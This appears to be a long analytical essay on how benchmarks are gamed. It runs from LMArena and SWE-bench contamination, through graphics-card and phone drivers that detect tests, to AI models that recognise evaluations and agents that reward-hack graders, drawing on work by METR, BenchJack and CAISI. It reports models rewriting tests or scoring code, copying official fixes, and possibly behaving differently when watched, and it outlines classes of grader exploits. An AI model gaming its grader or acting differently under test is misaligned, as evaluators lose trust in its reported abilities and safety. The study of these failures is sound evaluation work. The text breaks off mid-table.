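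On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In a launch post reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), Meta's head of generative AI wrote that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. The score put that version in second place. But according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, several testers found that Maverick performed very differently on other platforms, even with the instructions Meta recommended.

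LMArena responded within days. In a statement that Willison (2025) published on 8 April, it said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta had not made clear enough that the ranked model was a custom version built to appeal to human voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, changed its policies and added the version that Meta had actually released. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that this version ranked below rivals that were already months old, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

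Meta replied that it often experiments with different variants and had optimised this one for conversation. An executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores. In Meta's defence, its launch post did attribute the score to an experimental version. Oracle had similarly defended its discrete transactions by appealing to the wording of the rules. But Oracle's customers could switch on the option that produced its scores, whereas people who downloaded Maverick did not get the model that voters had ranked second.

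It is less clear what voters liked about the experimental version. LMArena's "style control" setting adjusts the ratings for features such as the length and formatting of answers. With the setting on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. Presentation therefore explains part of its success, but the model still ranked high, so either voters also liked something else about it or the adjustment missed part of the effect. If Meta had released that version, its customers would have got whatever the voters liked, and there would have been little to object to.

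### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

The most important recent case of contamination affected every developer that OpenAI examined, though no company had entered a special version. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Its tasks come from bug reports for 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the repair, and writes a change. It passes if the changed code passes tests the model has not seen. In 2024 OpenAI paid for a clean-up in which three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and that August it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it for nearly every major model.

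On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

To find out, its researchers ran an older model, o3, 64 times on the benchmark and picked out 138 problems that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

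| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so an agent that fixes the bug but gives its function a different name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs that the original programmer fixed at once, but the description includes only one.

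If no model could solve any of the 82 flawed problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The true limit could be higher, because OpenAI called the flawed problems "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable. It could also be lower, because OpenAI's engineers did not audit the other 362 problems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, or 6.2% of the benchmark. That is slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. One problem required a new option called "edit_only" in Django, a popular tool for building websites, though the description did not ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions the option and roughly which version of Django introduced it. That information is useful to a Django programmer, but it is poor evidence that the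 model can fix a bug nobody has fixed yet.

The researchers then looked for contamination more widely. They had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 could see the answers and had 15 turns to draw them out. A separate model judged how much each model had revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Each of the three tested models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word, and Gemini reproduced a repair from little more than the task's identification number.

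OpenAI published examples of strong contamination but no count, so the probe shows contamination in all three companies' models, but we can't tell from it how much any score rose as a result. OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but it also published evidence against its own model and gave up a benchmark it had paid to improve. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed" too.

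SPEC's rule against compilers that contain benchmark code would have disqualified all three models, whatever their developers intended, so a ruling against any one company would have been pointless. OpenAI dropped the test, as SPEC had dropped matrix300.

It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. But on 8 July, less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

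Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original code also remembers the names that the tests demand. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured the effect of faulty tests in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software development. In 25 of them, at least one test depended on a name or file path that an agent could not infer. Pieces of software with such a hidden requirement failed in 80.6% of published runs, compared with 48.4% for similar pieces without one. When Ding removed the affected tests, the overall ranking of the agents held up. A buyer could therefore still have used the leaderboard to choose between agents, but not to predict how often an agent would succeed.

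*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that leaderboards publish a second score on any cleaner subset of their tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, that subset might be the 418 problems in which the audit found no flaw. The second score would exclude known bad tests, but a model could still do well by remembering the answers to the good ones.

### Tests on tasks the developer did not have

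A held-out test avoids this by hiding its tasks from the developers whose models it measures. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes one for coding agents. The company licensed private code from working businesses and set tasks such as correcting a billing system or calculating taxes. It tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on ten tasks, with 640 attempts in all, or eight per task for each combination. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold did best, succeeding in 38.8% of attempts.

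That is less than half the record on SWE-bench Verified, but the difference doesn't measure contamination. The models and the work are different, and Specific Labs did not build a public set of tasks of the same kind and difficulty. The test also has only ten tasks, so an agent that always solves one more gains ten percentage points.

The gap between benchmarks and work inside AI companies is much larger. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR also uses a stricter version with an 80% success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of this stricter horizon with what OpenAI and Google had reported about their internal work. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times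 as long as Google's.

Those ratios provide little evidence of tuning to the test. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. The internal tasks were also messier than METR's. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on work that employees assign them than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check. A model that had never seen a benchmark task in training could show the same pattern.

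Vetto argues that contamination matters less than it seems to on ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026. In this benchmark, an agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs are open source, so models may well have trained on their code. But Vetto, whose version has 50 held-out tasks, says a model that has seen the code still may not be able to recall it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other.

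This is only an analogy, but it fits OpenAI's evidence fairly well. SWE-bench gives the model the original text of a public bug report, which is a strong cue for recalling the fix, while a program without its code is a much weaker one. The amount by which contamination inflates a score therefore depends on the form of the task as well as on whether the answer was in the training data.

### Measuring how much of a gain carries over

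SPEC's Test B clears an optimisation if it also speeds up an independent program. SPEC gives most weight to a gain on a real program that people use, less to one on any other program, and least to one on a "demonstration test", which is software written to investigate the optimisation. A similar test could directly measure how far an agent has been tuned to a benchmark, by checking whether training that raised its score also raised its performance on tasks that the developer did not have.

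Suppose that a developer adds a final stage of training on coding tasks that resemble a public benchmark of 500 problems. An outside firm writes another 500 problems by the same method, using unpublished code, and keeps them from the developer's training team. The firm tests the model before and after the extra stage, with these invented results:

| | Public problems | Fresh problems |
|---|---|---|
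| Before the extra training | 60% | 56% |
| After the extra training | 80% | 61% |
| Gain | 20 points | 5 points |

The model scored four points lower on the fresh problems before the extra training, perhaps because they are slightly harder. Comparing the gains instead of the final scores removes that difference. Five points of the 20-point gain carried over to the fresh problems, and the other 15 were specific to the public benchmark.

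This training would probably pass Test B, but users would see a much smaller improvement than the one in the public score. For agents, publishing the share of the gain that carries over is therefore more useful than publishing a pass or fail verdict.

The firm also needs enough problems. If the retrained model solved 55 problems that the old one had missed, and missed 30 that the old one had solved, its net gain on a 500-problem test would be 25 problems, or five points. The sampling error would be about 3.6 points either way, so the firm could be fairly confident that the gain was real. With 50 problems and the same proportions, the error would be about 11 points, so a held-out test the size of Vetto's could not distinguish this gain from no gain.

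The comparison works here because the suspect training came in a separate stage at the end. A SPEC tester can measure an optimisation's effect by switching it off and running the program ten more times, but nobody can switch off a bug report that a model read among trillions of words of web text. To measure the report's effect exactly, the developer would have to train a second model from the start without it, which is far too expensive for the largest models. The developer would also have to find every copy of the report, including discussions of the repair in blogs and release notes.

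Outsiders are worse off because they usually get only the finished model. They would see scores of 80% on the public problems and 61% on the fresh ones, but would not know how much of the 19-point gap came from the fresh problems being harder. They could test other companies' models for comparison. If those models scored four points lower on the fresh problems, difficulty could plausibly explain four of the 19 points. But OpenAI's probe found contamination in models from all three companies it examined, so the other models may also have an unfair advantage on the public problems.

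Scaffolds are the exception, because anyone with access to the model can replace one. A tester can run the model in the benchmark scaffold and in an ordinary one, on public and fresh tasks, and see whether the benchmark scaffold helps on both kinds of task. Vetto used one standard scaffold for its published results, which removes this form of tuning from the comparison but may underrate models designed for a different one.

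### How quickly the tests wear out

SPEC replaced its CPU 2017 suite after nine years, while OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. SPEC's suite lasted longer even though SPEC gives testers the source code of its programs. Even when an engineer knows a program in advance, the processor normally still has to do the computation, whereas a model that remembers a repair can skip most of the work. SPEC's scores also have no upper limit, because a computer can always be faster, but an agent's score can't exceed 100%.

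METR has run into that limit with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR's original tasks had shown time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America, and the November update added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones.

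METR needed longer tasks because models could already complete nearly all the old ones. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. If the estimate doubles every four months, models take about 15 months to improve that much, so the test could no longer distinguish a model from one a year ahead of it.

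Longer tasks restore some precision, but METR has to pay skilled people to do them first so that it knows how long they take. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. To keep pace with the models, the tasks would need to be about eight times as long after a year, and the cost would grow in proportion.

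Software also cannot check some of the most important work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, a researcher on the November report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

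## Products and models that recognise a test

Test recognition occurs when a system detects a test and changes its behaviour, so testers see one version of the product and customers get another. Other ways of raising a score also work outside the test. Cache blocking speeds up any program that multiplies large matrices, and a model that has memorised a bug fix can reproduce it for any user. The most notorious example of test recognition is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests. SPEC forbids compilers that recognise a benchmark by name, but makers of graphics cards and phones have sold products that did much the same. AI models can also recognise tests, even if nobody built them to.

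### ATI's driver and Quake III

A graphics card draws the images in a video game, and a program called a driver translates the game's instructions for the card. In 2001 reviewers relied heavily on one game, Quake III Arena, to compare how many frames per second different cards could draw. The website HardOCP made a copy of the game and changed every "Quake" in it to "Quack". Neowin's *ATI drivers geared for Quake 3* reports that, with ATI's new Radeon 8500 card, the copy ran about 15% slower than the original on the same computer.

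ATI's driver looked for Quake III by name and lowered the quality of its textures, the images that cover surfaces in the game. Smaller textures take less time to move through memory, so the card could draw more frames per second. When the game was renamed, the driver did not lower the texture quality.

The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended ATI on the grounds that the loss of quality was hard to see without enlarging the picture to four times its size, that many players lowered the game's settings themselves to gain speed, and that reviewers had the same driver as everyone else. These are good points about Quake III, whose players did get the extra speed. But reviewers used the game to judge how the card would run other games, which didn't get the speedup, and ATI told nobody about the trade-off until critics challenged it.

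ATI released a corrected driver that November. The hardware site AnandTech found that the picture now matched a rival card's, Nvidia's GeForce3 Ti 500, and that the Radeon was less than 4% slower, at 209 frames per second against 217. ATI also said that its other tuning for Quake III now worked in every game built on the same software.

### Nvidia's drivers and 3DMark03

The software company Futuremark wrote 3DMark03 to draw game-like scenes and give each graphics card a score. Nobody plays it, so Nvidia could not argue that its tuning for the program benefited players. Hardware makers helped to fund 3DMark03 by paying to join a "beta program", which Nvidia had left.

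Members of that programme had a version of 3DMark03 that let them move the camera freely. When they moved it off its usual path on a computer with an Nvidia card, part of the sky was missing. Nvidia's driver had cut the sky off just outside the normal view, which left the card with less to draw. The trick works only if the programmer knows in advance where the camera will point, because a player in a real game could look up and see the hole.

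Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) identified eight ways Nvidia's driver detected parts of the test, such as by looking for the loading screen or for particular shaders, the small programs that calculate how objects appear. Futuremark then made trivial changes to the test's code that altered neither the picture nor the amount of work, such as swapping two of the storage slots that a shader used. The driver no longer recognised the test, and the score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679. This was a drop of 19.4%. Futuremark reported it as 24.1%, which is how far the original score exceeded the corrected one. ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro lost 1.9%, almost all of it in one scene, so ATI's driver had apparently recognised that scene too.

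Nvidia questioned the findings. GameSpot's *Nvidia accused of cheating in 3DMark 03* quotes a representative who thought Futuremark had intentionally tried to make "our products look bad". In early June, after talks with Nvidia, Futuremark withdrew the accusation. In a statement reprinted by the German site Hartware, it called the driver's design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". Futuremark now accepted that different makers' chips ran best with different code. The Register's *FutureMark* (2003) gives an example: ATI's top chip calculated with 24-bit numbers, while Nvidia's could switch between 32 and 16 bits, so no setting allowed an exact comparison.

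That might justify replacing a shader with one that suits the chip, although the replacements slightly changed the picture. It doesn't justify removing the sky from the scene. The Register suspected that Futuremark couldn't risk antagonising Nvidia. But Futuremark kept the patch that blocked the detection. In September it published rules (Futuremark, 2003) that prohibited drivers from detecting 3DMark "directly or indirectly" unless Futuremark approved an exception to fix a specific hardware error. These rules would have banned the driver it had cleared in June.

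### Phones that ran faster for benchmark apps

Phone makers have a different reason to slow their products down in normal use. A processor running at full speed drains the battery and gets hot, so the phone's software raises and lowers the speed as needed. A phone that recognises a benchmark can stop holding the speed down for the few minutes the test lasts.

In July 2013, AnandTech's *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4* followed up a forum user's allegation that the Samsung phone's graphics chip ran at 533 MHz for certain benchmarks but at no more than 480 MHz for other apps. Samsung (2013) denied trying to improve benchmark results. It said that 533 MHz was the normal maximum, which the browser and camera could also use, and that the phone lowered it for some games to avoid an overload. Even by Samsung's account, though, the chip's clock speed was 11% higher in some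 benchmarks than in those games, whose performance a buyer might want to predict.

The practice was common. *They're (Almost) All Dirty* (Shimpi and Klug, October 2013) found that eight of 13 phones and tablets recognised at least one of seven benchmarks. Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 recognised six, and when it did, it went straight to its top processor speed instead of climbing gradually. The gains were small. On a graphics test called Basemark X, the Note 3 scored 3.3% higher in one mode and 10% higher in another than it did on a renamed copy of the test. All the leading phones appeared to recognise a test called Vellamo, so none gained much advantage over the others.

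Benchmark makers began building their own defences. Primate Labs' *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (2014) describes a "boost detector" that the company added to its Geekbench 3 app. After analysing thousands of reports from it, the company named ten Samsung and Sony devices that artificially raised their performance.

Later cases involved much larger gains. In September 2018 the safety-certification company UL, which had bought Futuremark, tested Huawei phones with the public 3DMark app and with a private version that ran identical tests. UL (2018) reported that scores from the public app were up to 47% higher, and removed four Huawei and Honor models from its rankings, one of them on AnandTech's evidence. *UL Delists Huawei Devices Due To Inaccurate Benchmarks* (Frumusanu, 2018) explains that Huawei had introduced a limit that quickly cut power use to about 4 to 4.5 watts in demanding 3D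 work, but its software did not apply the limit to a list of known benchmarks.

Huawei promised to let users switch on the same "Performance Mode" themselves. UL agreed to restore the scores once Huawei did, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei P20 Pro and other models get delisted from benchmark app*. UL permits fast modes that users can turn on, provided they are off by default.

Nubia, the maker of RedMagic gaming phones, made a similar argument in April 2026. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) reports that two models scored up to 24% higher on the public app than on a renamed copy, and that parts of the surface exceeded 50°C. In Android Authority's *Nubia defends the ethics of REDMAGIC 11 Pro benchmark manipulation* (2026), the company calls its settings transparent because owners can get the same performance in any app by choosing "Diablo Mode". This is a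 better defence than Huawei had in 2018, because the mode was already available. But the phone switched the mode on automatically for the benchmark, and UL found no way to prevent this. A buyer who left the settings alone would get a slower phone than the score suggested.

### Changing the label and keeping the work

Testers exposed most of these products by changing whatever the product might recognise, keeping the work the same, and comparing the scores.

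| Product | Test | What the testers changed | Advantage when the product recognised the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATI Radeon 8500, 2001 | Quake III | The program's name | About 18% |
| Nvidia GeForce FX 5900 Ultra, 2003 | 3DMark03 | Details of the code | 24% |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 3, 2013 | Basemark X | The app's name | 3% to 10% |
| Huawei and Honor phones, 2018 | 3DMark | Public app replaced by a private one | Up to 47% |
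| RedMagic 11 Pro, 2026 | 3DMark | The app's name | Up to 24% |

The method doesn't require access to the product's software or evidence of anyone's motives, but the change must not alter the work that the test sets. Futuremark checked this by running its altered test on other makers' cards, whose scores stayed within the 3% margin of error. Shimpi and Klug had more trouble with AndEBench, a processor test. The Note 3 scored 4.4% higher on the version it recognised, but the other version had been compiled differently, which accounted for some of the gap.

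Testers also have to change the feature that the product uses to recognise the test. Nvidia's driver looked for individual shaders, so it would probably still have recognised 3DMark03 under another name. Shimpi and Klug expected phone makers to move similarly from checking an app's name to checking how it behaves.

### How often models mention a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It attracted attention in 2024, when Anthropic put an out-of-place sentence into a long document to see whether Claude 3 Opus could find it. The model's answer identified the sentence and suggested that someone might have inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

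Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often the models mention a test. They usually have another model do the counting, and its instructions affect the result. The instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, tell the model to count hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about working in a "sandbox". An agent may call its surroundings a sandbox simply because they are one, so a stricter count would give a lower rate.

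*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects several such rates from earlier work. In 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that users don't share, and found that the model reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

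These rates are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo found that models without written reasoning mentioned a test in fewer than 1% of runs, but their behaviour did not clearly show that they were unaware of being tested.

### How well models tell tests from real use

Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise a test by asking them directly. Most of the team were at the research programme LASR Labs, and two were at the UK AI Security Institute. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including coding sessions that programmers had made public. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, including whether the likely motivation was to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

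The researchers summarised each model's results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three big developers did best. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rise is harder to interpret because Haiku is a small model and Opus a large one. The study did not include the Fable or GPT-6 models, so the current figures may well be higher.

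Models may recognise tests more easily when they work as agents. In an earlier study by Needham and colleagues, which used 1,000 transcripts, the best result was 0.83 overall but 0.95 on agent tasks.

Even so, a model's judgement is far less reliable than a phone's check of an app's name. Opus 4.6's score of 0.89 means it gets about one pair in nine the wrong way round. A model's answers can also depend on which question it is asked. Researchers tested GPT-5.4 on transcripts from a software benchmark and from GDPval, a test built on professional work. The model almost never mentioned a test when they asked about the motivation behind the work, but more than 89% of its answers did when they asked about the work's origin. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of practical tasks.

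This measurement has a problem similar to AndEBench's. Li and colleagues had six models rate real-use transcripts from all six, and every model rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as looking most like real use. The model that produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. A collection that mixes transcripts from different models can therefore change how the models rank. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction, but they warn that such biases can be larger than the differences between the models.

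### What recognition does to behaviour

The drivers and phones always used recognition to raise a score, but a model that recognises a test could behave better or worse. It might behave well because it detects signs of being watched, or badly because it treats the test as a simulation with no real consequences. In a capability test, it might use information about tests to score higher, or deliberately underperform.

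A simple check is to compare the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 runs, a rate of 2%. It mentions a test in 800 runs, and all 20 cases of misbehaviour are among the other 200. The rate in those 200 is 10%, five times the overall rate.

But the 10% isn't necessarily what customers would see. The agent probably voiced suspicion most often in the least realistic scenarios, which may also differ in other ways, such as offering less temptation. In some of the 200 runs where it voiced no suspicion, the agent may have recognised the test without saying so. To find out how recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to vary whether the agent recognises the test while keeping the scenario the same, as HardOCP did when it renamed Quake III.

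As a model reads text, it internally produces long lists of numbers, and researchers have found patterns in these numbers that distinguish tests from real use. They can weaken or strengthen a pattern while the model works on an unchanged task. Li and colleagues report that two research teams did this in 2025, that Anthropic did it for its system cards on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and that safety-relevant behaviour changed as a result.

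This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of runs, because it shows that recognition can cause a change in behaviour. It still needs a control like Futuremark's, because altering a model's internal numbers might make the model less careful in general. Researchers should also alter an unrelated pattern by the same amount and check that the behaviour stays the same. Evaluators can't use the size of the effect in one model on one test to work out how far to correct another model's score.

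The alternative is to make the test more realistic. In 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll proposed on OpenAI's alignment blog that testers take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the new model write its own. The user's messages are then genuine, but the earlier replies still come from another model, and Li and colleagues found that this affects how realistic the conversation looks. Even after they replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, those that had begun with a Claude model looked more like real use than those that had begun with GPT or Gemini models. Replaying is also harder with agents, because the tester has to simulate whatever files and services the new model uses.

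### A ban with no code to inspect

A model's ability to recognise tests can develop without anyone deciding that it should, whereas someone at Nvidia chose which shaders the driver should look for and wrote the code to replace them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), cited by Li and colleagues, found that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about the test itself during reinforcement learning that was meant only to improve its capabilities. This is not very surprising, because working out who wrote a request and why is part of understanding it, and customers want models to be good at that.

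Futuremark's ban on detecting a test "directly or indirectly" makes little sense for models. A developer could break the rule without doing anything wrong, and could not comply by deleting a line of code. It could train the model to stop mentioning tests, but the model might still recognise them, and evaluators would lose one of their few ways to tell.

UL also requires a device to run the benchmark as it would any other application, and this requirement would work better. It applies to what the product does, regardless of cause or intent. The equivalent for an AI model would be a requirement to behave the same way in a test as in real use, even if it can tell the difference.

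Checking this is harder for outsiders than it was with graphics cards and phones. HardOCP needed only a Radeon card and an altered copy of a game. A tester who wants to weaken a pattern inside a model needs access to its internal numbers, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't give to ordinary customers of their leading models. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark for testers without that access, so it relies on asking the model whether a transcript comes from a test. Nobody has yet established that models answer honestly.

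## Passing the test without doing the task

Graders usually check for signs that a task is complete, not the task itself. They might check whether certain tests pass for a coding agent, or whether the right records changed for an agent that changes flight bookings. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task. The RedMagic phones did run 3DMark faster, but an agent that exploits its grader may have done none of the work.

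### How the TPC and SPEC checked the work

A database can confirm a deposit as soon as the new balance is in memory, or it can wait until it has written a record to disk, which takes longer. Customers can't tell the difference until the power fails and deposits held only in memory are lost. If a benchmark counted only confirmed transactions per second, vendors could score higher by confirming deposits before writing them to disk.

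From TPC-A onwards, the TPC therefore required vendors to show that their transactions had the four ACID properties. Atomicity means that all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do, so a deposit can't reach the customer's account but miss the branch's. Consistency means that the database still obeys its rules after the transaction, such as that related totals agree. Isolation means that transactions running at the same time don't interfere with each other, and durability means that a confirmed transaction survives a failure. TPC's *ACID Tests*, a summary of the requirements for TPC-C, lists three failures the system must recover from: loss of power, memory, or a storage device such as a disk. A database that confirmed deposits too early would fail the power test, because the latest deposits would be missing after the restart.

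SPEC had an easier job, because its programs have known correct outputs. Its tools compare each run's output with the expected one, and a run with the wrong output doesn't count, so a compiler can't gain speed by breaking the program. But the check doesn't show how the computer arrived at the answer. Intel's compiler produced the right output for Xalan, and a compiler that worked out most of matrix300's answer in advance would have passed too.

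Agents make this kind of checking harder. Their tasks often have many acceptable outcomes, and an agent may run on the same computer as its grader, with tools that can read and change files and run programs.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out what a trustworthy agent benchmark needs. They studied 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, and drew up 43 checks:

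- Ten checks cover task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark targets.
- Twenty cover outcome validity, which means that a pass from the grader shows that the agent completed the task.
- Thirteen cover reporting, including known flaws and statistical uncertainty.

The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on outcome validity, seven on task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

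One of the failures was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader passes the agent on these tasks if the booking records stay the same. An agent that only returns empty replies therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, adds that the empty-reply agent also beat the newer o3-mini. These scores are therefore useless for comparing the two models, even if neither cheated.

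The size of the error varied widely between benchmarks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, changed the numbers it fed to each program but never the shape of the data, and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, the overestimate was at most 5.2%. Some errors lowered scores instead. In OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release, and one agent's score on the Chrome tasks was 28 points too low. The count of seven failures in ten therefore shows that faults are common, but it doesn't measure how wrong a typical score is.

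Some newer benchmarks follow the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes one for machine-learning research. A separate agent calculates the scores on data that the tested agent can't access, and another checks every run for attempts to game the evaluation.

### Perfect scores with no tasks solved

Zhu and colleagues looked mainly for flaws in how benchmarks set and grade tasks. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, asked how high a program could score if it attacked the grader instead of doing the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports the results, which the team published in April. Without solving a single task, the program scored 100% or very close to it on six of eight benchmarks. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld.

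In May the team automated the search for weaknesses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, find where the grader handles material that a tested agent controls, and build an exploit. To keep the attack realistic, the team required the exploit to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a test. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied.

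The researchers found 219 flaws and sorted them into eight classes. The last column below shows how many benchmarks had each class as a main flaw. Four benchmarks had two main flaws.

| Class of weakness | What goes wrong | Benchmarks, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can get at the reference solution | 2 |
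| Unsafe execution | The grader runs code or data that the agent supplied | 2 |
| Judge manipulation | Text in the agent's answer can sway a grading model | 0 |
| Weak text matching | An answer passes because it contains certain words | 1 |
| Gaps in grading logic | An agent can earn full marks without doing the full task | 1 |
| Misplaced trust | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter | 4 |
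| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that its task doesn't require | 0 |

SWE-bench Verified was among the nine, and so was SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in its place three months earlier.

Repairs worked on some benchmarks. The first round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Two more rounds reduced the share to under 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A different attacker might still find exploits on those two that BenchJack missed. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues argue that such benchmarks need a redesign, because a patch can't separate an agent from a grader that runs in the same process.

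These results do not show that any company obtained a published score this way. BenchJack had instructions to find exploits, while an agent in an ordinary test has instructions to fix a bug or book a flight. Published scores are also too low to suggest cheating on this scale. The exploit for SWE-bench Verified passes nearly every problem, but the best score OpenAI cited in February was 80.9%.

An agent could still exploit the grader on a few tasks, and no one could tell from the total score. Wang and colleagues cite one published score that included such passes. The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied the official fix from the project's history for about a quarter of its correct answers. It might have solved some of those problems anyway, so its score without copying could be between about 61% and 81%.

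### How often agents cheat unprompted

METR reported in 2025 that models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were exploiting its tests of software development and AI research. *Background*, a page from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), quotes METR as saying that models were "attempting (often successfully)" to raise their scores by changing tests or scoring code, finding existing answers, or using other loopholes.

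The rate depended heavily on the task. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% of runs on certain tasks in RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, where the model could see the scoring function. Wang and colleagues, citing METR, give a rate of more than 30% of evaluation runs, but the rate could be much lower on tests that hide the scoring function.

CAISI found much lower rates in its own tests. According to Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, the centre built an AI tool to search the logs of its past evaluations, and staff checked each case of successful cheating that they reported.

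| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs with a pass obtained this way |
|---|---|---|
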